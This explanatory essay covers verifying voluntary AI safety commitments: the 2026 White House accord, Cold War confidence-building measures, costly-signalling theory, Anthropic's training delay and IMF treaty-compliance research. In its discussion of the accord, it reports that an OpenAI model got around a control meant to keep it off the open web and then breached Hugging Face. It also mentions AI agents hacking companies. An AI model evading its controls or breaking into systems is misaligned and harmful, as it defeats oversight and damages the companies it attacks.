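# Observable actions that separate signing an AI agreement from honoring it

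## AI safety agreements and the European precedent

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a two-page set of voluntary promises about the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Six US technology companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because President Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The term covers AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), and doesn't imply machines that outthink people.

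*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments the companies made. Each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into technical systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the problems are fixed.

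A company that ignored all four would face no penalty under the accord. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Trump called the promises "morally binding". Trump also told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to get into them. If true, this is a problem for the commitment on external auditors. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed a path towards self-regulation but listed questions that it leaves open. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

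The government has other ways to put pressure on the companies. Trump has set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders warned developers in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the four, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The government also has stronger powers. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks in mid-2026, and how officials made OpenAI delay and stagger the release of another model. In those cases officials were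 reacting to what the models could do, not to a broken promise, and the reported terms of the accord do not connect such measures to broken promises.

### What an outsider could check

Compliance means doing what an agreement requires. Verification means checking whether a signatory complies, using methods the signatory does not fully control. A company that promised to appoint an auditor complies by appointing one, but if the only evidence is its own press release, nobody has verified its compliance.

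For two months the four commitments had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the task force and accepted some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five dated commitments from the White House statement, and they differ a good deal in how much they would let an outsider see:

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could see | What would stay hidden |
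|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An announcement, perhaps names and job titles | Whether the team is new, and whether anyone heeds it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, which the auditor can confirm | What the auditor may examine, and whom it may tell |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself | Whether the work follows it |
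| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them | The standards, and how the models measure up |
| 31 January 2027 | As an aim only, have an independent committee of directors meet and consider whether the company is complying | At most, a statement that the committee met | What the committee read and decided |

Appointing an auditor is probably the most informative of the five, because it brings in a second party that has its own reputation and could contradict the company. But the deadline applies only to the hiring, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the accord, their reports go to the board committee, so the public would presumably learn the findings only if the company chose to release them.

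The roadmap is the easiest promise to check because a company only has to publish it. A roadmap with dates and named controls would let outsiders test whether the company follows through, but a page of intentions would also meet the deadline. The board review is a weaker commitment still. Under the White House's wording, reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company could claim to have kept its promise even if the committee never met.

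On the internal team and its controls, Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading developers had such guardrails before they signed, and that the guardrails do not always hold. One OpenAI model got around an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the open web, then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball, citing a New York Times account of company emails, adds that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the breach and that the company ignored them. An outsider who had confirmed only that OpenAI had controls and staff who worried about them would therefore have learned very little.

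The identity of the sixth signatory is also unclear, because reports from September name xAI and the December reports name SpaceX. Elon Musk signed and heads both businesses, so the substance may not change, but anyone checking a promise has to know which organisation made it and which data centres and models it covers.

### Who signs and who can enforce

The Joint Commitment is a company pledge, and other kinds of AI agreement work differently. The most important facts about an agreement for an outsider are who has signed it and whether anyone can force the signatory to honor it.

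A company that makes a pledge is largely responsible for enforcing it. Customers, employees, investors and newspapers can embarrass the company if it breaks its promise, and sometimes cost it money, but none of them can order it to keep the promise.

In the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI poses serious risks and that they should work together on them. No court or inspectorate enforces it. Britain now wants something more definite. In a statement of 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact, which is still only a proposal, would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks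 and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. An outsider could at least look for disclosure and independent checks, but "human oversight" might mean almost anything until somebody specifies which acts count.

Binding law differs from both because a third party can punish violations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed exactly a year before the Joint Commitment, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars for a violation. Such a law still needs verification, since a regulator cannot punish what it does not know about, but it makes concealment itself an offence. Sponsors from several states do not consider the matter settled, and their *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors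 of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes recent reports of AI agents hacking companies as a warning shot.

An agreement between the United States and China would have no such third party. If one state concluded that the other was cheating, it could do little more than protest, retaliate or withdraw. The two governments have made one narrow joint statement, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It gave neither side any means of checking the other. Both sides would presumably need such means before risking a wider agreement, for instance one to slow the development of the most capable systems.

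In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later, by Nolan's count. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, but their companies did not. The statement does not mention verification, but experts whose views Nolan reports interpret it as a request for verification. They argue that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it, so the developers want a neutral party that can confirm that a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the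 same rules.

This reading is reasonable, because the statement expresses concern that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and a promise to "slow down if you do" is worthless to a party that cannot see what the other is doing. On this view, some agreements need verification to begin at all, as well as to catch cheats. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented when he signed that companies could start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government takes part.

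### The European measures

The Cold War in Europe provides the longest record of rivals trying to make their conduct visible to each other. Each alliance feared that the other might use a military exercise as cover for preparing an attack. From 1975 onwards, they adopted confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices that make conduct more visible without limiting forces or capabilities. Examples include giving notice and admitting observers. A state could hold an exercise of any size if it notified the others.

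- **1975, Helsinki Final Act.** Thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada, agreed to announce their largest military manoeuvres in advance, and could invite observers if they wished.
- **1986, Stockholm Document.** The same states lowered the size at which notice became due, made invitations to observers compulsory for larger exercises, and accepted inspections on their territory that they had no right to refuse.
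- **1990, Vienna Document.** They added a yearly exchange of information about their forces, visits to check that information, and a procedure for demanding an explanation of unusual military activity.
- **1992, second edition.** After the Soviet Union broke up, the participants extended the measures to the new states of Central Asia and lowered the thresholds again.
- **1994, third edition.** States also began to share their defence plans and budgets under the document.
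- **1999, fourth edition.** A new chapter encouraged neighbours to agree on stricter measures among themselves.
- **2011, fifth edition.** The changes were mostly procedural, together with an undertaking to reissue the document at least every five years.

Parts of this history resemble the situation in AI fairly closely. The participants were rivals who expected each other to cheat if they could gain from it. Enforcement was weak because the Final Act and its successors bind states politically, not legally, and no court could fine a state for failing to announce a military exercise. The participants also had secrets to keep, so every measure had to reveal enough to be useful without revealing everything. A developer has much the same problem when it lets an outside tester examine its model while guarding the model from competitors.

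The measures also correspond loosely to three things an AI signatory could do. It could give notice before it deploys a new model, as states announce military exercises. It could let outside evaluators examine the model, as states admit observers and inspectors. And it could report the computing power it uses to train and run models, as states exchange figures on troops and equipment.

### Whether the comparison misleads

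One objection is that methods that worked on tanks may not work on AI, because AI development is harder to observe. Moving a division takes trains, fuel and several weeks, and satellites can photograph most of it. A training run happens inside a building that looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The finished model is a file, which its owner can copy in hours.

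An AI agreement would also differ from the Stockholm Document because governments would be making promises about companies they do not run, rather than armies they command. These companies merge, change their names, rent their computing power from one another and sometimes go bankrupt.

Another worry, less specific to AI, is that Soviet openness may have been a result of better relations with the West rather than a cause. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspection on its soil for decades and accepted it in 1986 under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations for reasons of his own. If so, rivals who copied the measures without a similar improvement in relations might end up with formal agreements but little real openness.

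The usual reply is that the comparison concerns methods of verification, not strategy. Anyone designing a verification system must decide the size at which obligations begin, how much notice to require, who chooses the place and time of a visit, what the host may close off, and what happens after a refusal. The Europeans answered all of these questions, some of them badly, and states that wanted to hide something then looked for the gaps. Negotiators of AI agreements can learn from that experience even if language models are unlike tank regiments and Washington's relations with Beijing are unlike its past relations with Moscow.

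The difference in visibility between troops and data centres is also limited. Satellites showed where troops were but not why they were there, and disputes in Europe were often about purpose, or about whether several small exercises were really one large one. Data centres have visible signs too, including buildings, power lines, cooling plants and large orders of chips. Dealing with companies rather than states has advantages as well as drawbacks. A legislature can compel a company to hand over records, a court can fine it, and its employees can resign and talk to a newspaper, an option Soviet officers did not have.

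This reply seems to work for notice and for access, where the problems are mostly in how the rule is written. It works less well for compute. European states could check a neighbour's reports against what their own satellites and intelligence services saw, but an outsider who receives a figure for training compute has much less to check it against. The reply also doesn't answer the worry about cause and effect, though it narrows the question about the European record from whether the measures made rivals peaceful, which is hard to establish, to whether they exposed a state that was cheating, which can be studied through actual cases.

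### Earlier proposals for AI

Several researchers have tried to apply such measures to AI, at first mainly to its military uses. Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), recommended transparency and confidence-building measures among nuclear-armed states, as well as talks on limiting the use of AI in nuclear forces. Horowitz and Scharre's proposals in *AI and International Stability* (2021) included an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which gave ships and aircraft rules for operating close to each other. Puscas, writing for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in *AI and International Security* (2023), first classified the risks so that states could choose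 measures to fit them, separating failures of the technology itself from its effects on escalation, miscalculation and the spread of weapons.

Shoker and colleagues moved the idea from armies to the developers of general-purpose models in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. They discuss six measures:

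- hotlines for use in a crisis;
- sharing information about incidents;
- published descriptions of models and their limits;
- watermarks and other marks of where content comes from;
- joint exercises, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults;
- sharing datasets and evaluations.

Companies have since adopted some of these, at least in part. They now routinely publish descriptions of new models, and the reporting system that Michael is to build for the Super Intelligence Force would be a form of incident sharing, though with the government as the recipient. In the European sequence, however, the six mostly belong to the Helsinki stage, where participants choose what to share and with whom. None of them gives an outsider the right that states accepted at Stockholm, to name a place and go there even if the host objects. The external auditor of the Joint Commitment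 also belongs to the Helsinki stage, since the company chooses and pays the auditor.

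## When an action is evidence that a promise is being kept

Almost any conduct is consistent with a promise to develop AI "responsibly", so nobody can check the promise until it is restated as a claim that could turn out to be false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three approaches to verifying them, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

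If the United States and China promised each other not to race towards dangerous AI, no outsider could name the day either of them broke the promise. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* sets out a much more definite rule as a test case. Each state would have to declare in advance, and accept monitoring of, any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips that the agreement covers. Whether an undeclared run of that size took place on those chips has a yes-or-no answer. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by developers of verification tools, gives a smaller example, which is a promise that a given set of computers only runs finished models (inference) and does not train new ones.

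The three approaches would presumably test this smaller claim with different evidence. Under oversight, an auditor would read the operator's records and question its staff. Under an infrastructure-based approach, the chips or the data centre would record what they ran. The third approach would rely on mathematical proof. Dong observes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's data or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

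A precise, checkable claim, however, covers less than the promise behind it. A developer can keep to the claim and still defeat the promise's purpose, for example by reaching the same result through several runs that each stay below the threshold. Claims that something did not happen are also particularly hard to support. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report, lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the challenges for AI agreements. Inspectors can prove a violation by finding one undeclared run, but if they find none, they have ruled out only the places where they looked. Precise claims also still need outside evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this point about recent regulations that rely on developers to report on their own systems.

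### How much one action should count

An observer who sees a signatory do something should ask how often a complying signatory would do it, and how often a cheating one would. Dividing the complier's rate by the cheat's rate gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the action is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the action should count. The rule for using it, Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds:

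odds of compliance afterwards = odds of compliance before × likelihood ratio

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, since nobody has measured the real ones for AI agreements. Suppose the observer starts by assuming a 50% chance that the signatory will comply.

- **Signing.** 98% of compliers sign, and so do 90% of cheats. The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, and belief in compliance rises from 50% to about 52%.
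- **Accepting an inspection.** Among those who signed, 80% of compliers accept and 10% of cheats do. The ratio is 8, and belief rises from 52% to about 90%.
- **Refusing the inspection.** 20% of compliers refuse and 90% of cheats do. The ratio is about 0.22, and belief falls from 52% to about 20%.

Signing an AI agreement is weak evidence that a party will honor it, because parties that intend to cheat sign almost as readily as those that intend to comply. The strength of the evidence depends on how many would-be cheats refuse to sign, not on the solemnity of the ceremony or the sincerity of the honest signatories.

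The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. A rival government that puts the initial chance that the signatory will keep its promise at 10%, rather than 50%, ends at about 49% after seeing the same signature and the same acceptance of inspections. Two reasonable observers can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from an action is and still disagree about whether to trust the signatory. The figures for inspection also have to describe parties that have already signed. If a cheat signs and accepts visits for the same reason, because it is confident of hiding what it does, then accepting visits adds much less evidence than multiplying the figures would indicate.

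### When a cheat will decline

Whether cheats really would accept inspection less often than compliers depends on what inspection costs each of them. An action separates the two when it costs a complier less than the benefit of being believed, and costs a cheat more than that benefit:

cost to a complier < benefit of being believed < cost to a cheat

The benefit might be that a rival holds back in return, or that a regulator relaxes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is worth 10. Everyone who accepts an inspection loses 3 in staff time and disruption, and a cheat loses another 20 as a penalty if the inspectors catch it.

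| Party | Expected cost of accepting | Benefit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 3 | 10 | Accepts |
| Cheat, 60% chance of detection | 3 + (0.6 × 20) = 15 | 10 | Declines |
| Cheat, 20% chance of detection | 3 + (0.2 × 20) = 7 | 10 | Accepts |

At a 60% chance of detection, only a complier accepts inspection, so accepting is good evidence of compliance. At 20% a cheat accepts too, so accepting is no evidence. A cheat starts to accept when the chance of detection falls below 35%, the point at which its expected loss equals the benefit. An observer who still applies a likelihood ratio of 8 to the weaker inspection suffers from false reassurance, which is unwarranted trust in a cheat that has passed the agreed checks. This is arguably worse than no inspection, because without one the observer would have remained suspicious.

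The table assumes that a complier and a cheat value being believed equally. This is doubtful for an agreement to slow down AI development, because a complier gains some safety if its rival slows down too, while a cheat gains that safety and a lead over the rival. If being believed were worth 16 to the cheat, it would accept the stronger inspection too, because it would lose only 15 by doing so. Designers would then need better detection or a heavier penalty to separate the two.

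### The price of being open

An inspection meant to establish whether a data centre is training a model may also reveal how the developer trains, how good its chips are and where its security is weak. Suppose this disclosure adds a loss of 8. A complier's total loss from inspection rises from 3 to 11, more than the benefit of 10, so it declines, as a cheat does, even though it has nothing to hide about its compliance.

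Refusing an inspection is weak evidence of cheating when inspections are intrusive, because honest parties often refuse too. If 85% of compliers and 90% of cheats refused, a refusal would lower an observer's estimate of the probability of compliance only from 52% to about 51%, compared with 20% in the earlier example. A government that treats every such refusal as proof of cheating will misjudge many honest parties.

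Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used it to explain why arms control is so rare, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. These requirements can conflict because the obvious way to raise the chance of detection is to let inspectors see more. In the example, an agreement works only if detection is good enough to deter cheating and a complier loses less than 7 from disclosure. For some activities, no inspection may meet both conditions, and the parties will then have no agreement even if both would have kept one.

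*Verification for International AI Governance* lists this trade-off among the challenges for AI, and companies face a version of it too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive information that the company will not share publicly. Anyone trying to verify a pause in training would need that information.

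In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage calls a developer benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. Brundage thinks this is inherently difficult to demonstrate because AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. Disclosing the information needed to prove it may also compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

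Several of Brundage's proposals can be read as ways to lower the 8 without changing the chance of detection. A neutral auditor can examine the evidence and confirm a claim without passing the evidence on. A law can require every developer to disclose the same information, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage by going first. Rivals can exchange information in small steps, each waiting for the other to reciprocate, which limits what either loses if the other stops. He also wants high-profile pilots modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

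Technical work could help in the same way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws on three types of nuclear agreement and finds that, if substantial preparation is done first, the foreseeable difficulties for AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. That preparation includes developing a way to check hardware securely and affordably, without exposing private information. The Oxford report is similarly optimistic that near-term research and policy can reduce costs and security concerns. Neither judgement is evidence that the methods work yet, and an agreement that needs them cannot start until they do.

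States also have a more basic reason for secrecy, which better technology would not remove. The War on the Rocks example assumes that both states want to avoid surprising each other, which is plausible if neither expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that does expect this would lose far more from disclosure than its trade secrets, and might refuse even an inspection that exposed none of them.

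### Costly is different from hard to fake

Cost is only one thing that can stop a cheat from copying an honest party. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, and a liar can send one as easily as anyone else. An index is an act or fact that the receiver believes is inherently connected to the sender's real abilities or intentions.

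For an observer, a tamper-evident record of what a cluster of chips ran last month is better evidence that a developer is keeping its promises than a billion-dollar gift to a safety charity. A rich developer that intends to break its promises can make the same gift. The record may cost very little to produce, but a cheat cannot produce a clean one without defeating the mechanism that reveals tampering.

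Indices can fail too, usually once the sender learns which one the observer relies on. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Brundage mentions, a car's exhaust during a test seemed to show directly how much it polluted, until regulators learned that the company's software recognised the test and cut emissions during it. He gives a similar example for AI, in which a laboratory deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors, so that they get a real test result for the wrong model.

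### Four ways to pay for a signal

When cost does make an action credible, it matters who bears the cost and when. In a 1997 article on foreign policy, James Fearon described two mechanisms. A state sinks costs when it spends something now that it can't recover. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down, for instance by making a threat in public. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. These two differences allow four combinations, so Quek adds installment costs, which the sender will bear in future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender bears now but can offset later by keeping its word.

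CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has suggested AI examples of all four:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a promise-breaker pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
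| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification, including accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, a promise-keeper can offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Real signals often mix several of these. In Quek's main example, the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep an installment cost. Reducible costs are less familiar. One example is John F. Kennedy's evacuation of the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The evacuation meant that the United States would lose less in a war, which made its threat of one more believable, even though its odds of winning had not improved.

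Each mechanism has its own weakness when the promise is about AI. Sunk and installment costs are the same for a complier and a cheat, so they separate the two only if the complier values being believed more. That is plausible for a threat of war, because a state that badly wants the territory will accept higher costs to be believed. But when the promise is to slow down, the cheat may well value being believed more, for the reason given above. Testing facilities are also useful to a developer that wants to know how powerful its models are, whether or not it means to restrain them.

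Tied hands look better because they penalize only a party that breaks its word, but they work only if someone can detect the breach. A public commitment to test every model doesn't bind a developer if no outsider can tell whether the tests took place. This fairly describes the voluntary promises companies made in the 2026 Joint Commitment, except where an auditor is free to speak. Reducible costs have a similar problem. A developer that spends heavily on interpretable models gets its money back if customers or regulators reward the result, and they may reward it whether or not the developer keeps its other promises.

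### How people on the receiving end respond

A signal can carry good information and still fail to persuade anyone. Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk service in December 2017. Every participant read that Country X was threatening Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each then learned that the threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran from "costless" to "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. The ratings ran from 0, very unlikely, to 6, very likely, and the averages were as follows:

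| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk costs and tied hands, only a high cost made the threat significantly more credible. Threats with a low cost scored slightly below free ones, which fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, though the difference was small enough to be chance. High installment costs did not do significantly better than no cost, and did only marginally better than low ones. Quek suspects this is because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step.

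The last finding is less secure than it looks. In the experiment, a sender with reducible costs paid an amount up front and got all of it back if it carried out its threat. Like a sender with tied hands, it therefore ended up paying nothing if it kept its word and the full amount if it did not. The scores for the two are almost the same at low cost (4.04 and 4.18) and at high cost (4.95 and 4.91). They differ mainly at zero cost, where every group judged a free threat and only the wording varied. Scores there ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone shifted them by more than a point. The apparent advantage of reducible costs comes mostly from the low score of their costless version.

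The participants were also ordinary Americans judging a threat between imaginary countries, whereas a foreign ministry would be weighing a promise of restraint from a known rival. Quek cites a study by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon in which a sample of political elites responded to costly signals much as the public did. This gives some reason to think the findings apply to elites, but less reason to think they apply to promises.

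An earlier experiment by Quek, from 2016, casts more doubt on whether sinking costs earns trust. Players had a real incentive to do well, and Quek randomly gave some senders more resolve than others. Resolved senders chose to sink costs more often, as the theory predicts, so the signal did contain information. Yet receivers backed down equally often whether or not they saw it. Historical evidence on tied hands is no more encouraging. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and, as Quek reports, found little sign that fear of a public climbdown had played a crucial part in any of them.

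CSET warns that AI companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other industries and countries, and that officials can misread a signal if they lack the context to judge it. A six-week delay may seem enormous inside a company whose rivals are a few months behind, but trivial to an official used to weapons programmes that take 20 years. CSET recommends that policymakers rehearse such signals in exercises and in talks with competitor nations. This is sensible, because a signal won't change the receiver's mind if only the sender understands how strong the evidence is.

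### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several voluntary steps by Anthropic. Two are a useful test because the Joint Commitment required neither. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research to make future models more capable.

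The training delay ran from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a discussion post on the forum LessWrong. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei says no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

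Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the course of AI development. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. The delay stops one training run, while research that improves later runs continues. Amodei's much larger figure could also be right, because it concerns the company's place in a race rather than when dangerous capabilities arrive.

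A delay is evidence of sincerity to the extent that it would have been a greater sacrifice for a company that did not care about safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one set of pretraining runs and would use the computers for post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, as it would have done anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up very little by delaying, and an insincere company could have announced the same thing. A choice that circumstances forced is not evidence of good intentions either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act for reasons that are not obvious.

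The company also benefits a good deal from being believed. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. This is part of his strategy for getting rivals to behave better, and it may work, but a company with worse intentions would also want the recruits.

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently check the delay, because that would mean comparing what happened with what the company had planned, and outsiders never saw the plan. The promise would have been stronger if it had stated a date and a size limit in advance, such as no pretraining run above a stated number of operations before 15 January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety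 and security progress by January", but without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the company ought to be satisfied.

Employees could expose a false claim, and another commenter thought that somebody would. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before the essay. A false statement might therefore bring lawsuits from investors as well as embarrassment. Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report false claims of this kind. Still, employees can only expose a lie they recognise, and a company would not need to lie about a delay that was merely convenient.

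The best-placed outsider is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has had roughly the access of an Anthropic employee since October. Its staff could compare the training schedules from before and after the decision and publish what they found. In September, Amodei described such embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic could not take back. This objection is strong against relying on METR as a regulator, which would have to stop the company from doing something, but weaker against relying on it to report a simple fact. Even then, METR's report would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had no power to dismiss METR.

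Johnson's report conflates the training delay with a separate pause, in which Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The release pause is much easier to observe, because customers can see whether a new model is on sale. It also costs the company revenue. But customers cannot tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready.

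Each 14-day wait is short, but together the waits could add up to more than the training delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests that a law might begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The same forecasters estimate that this would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model.

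In Quek's terms the wait is an installment cost. Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it at any time. It will be most tempted to do so when a new model is much better at research than the last and a rival has just released something similar, which is also when keeping to the wait would be most informative. Announcing the wait publicly tied Anthropic's hands a little, because abandoning it would embarrass a company that wants the law to impose a longer one. But quietly ignoring the wait would embarrass Anthropic only if someone found out.

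The wording leaves room for circumvention as well. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. It would also have to say when training ends, because a nearly finished version may already be good enough to help researchers. And it would have to say whether a study that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capabilities research. With those terms settled, evaluators with access to the company's usage records could check after every new model that no one used it on a defined list of projects for 14 days after a stated moment.

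## What a signature alone has predicted

Political scientists have studied whether states keep the treaties they sign, and one of their fullest debates concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. States that sign it promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as those for imports or loan interest. Signing is voluntary and permanent. The IMF publishes data on states' policies, so outsiders can see which states keep the promise.

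Signatories behave better. Using yearly records of up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that states imposed restrictions in 26% of the years on record when they had signed, compared with 76% when they had not. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference the signature caused.

### Whether signing changes conduct

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that the promise itself restrains governments. Signing commits a state to a published standard, brings regular consultations with IMF staff, and gives investors and other governments grounds to complain. A government that then restricts payments damages its reputation, and investors can take their business to a neighbouring country. After adjusting for economic conditions, Simmons estimated the probability of restrictions at 0.87 for a non-signatory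 and 0.69 for an otherwise identical signatory. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country's last restrictions and had nearly disappeared after six. The IMF rarely punished anyone, and countries that borrowed from it were more likely to restrict payments, so Simmons attributed the effect to markets.

Von Stein objects that a similar gap could appear even if signing did nothing. The IMF usually urges a country to sign only after it has removed most of its restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. Comparing signatories with other states therefore mixes any effect of signing with differences that existed beforehand.

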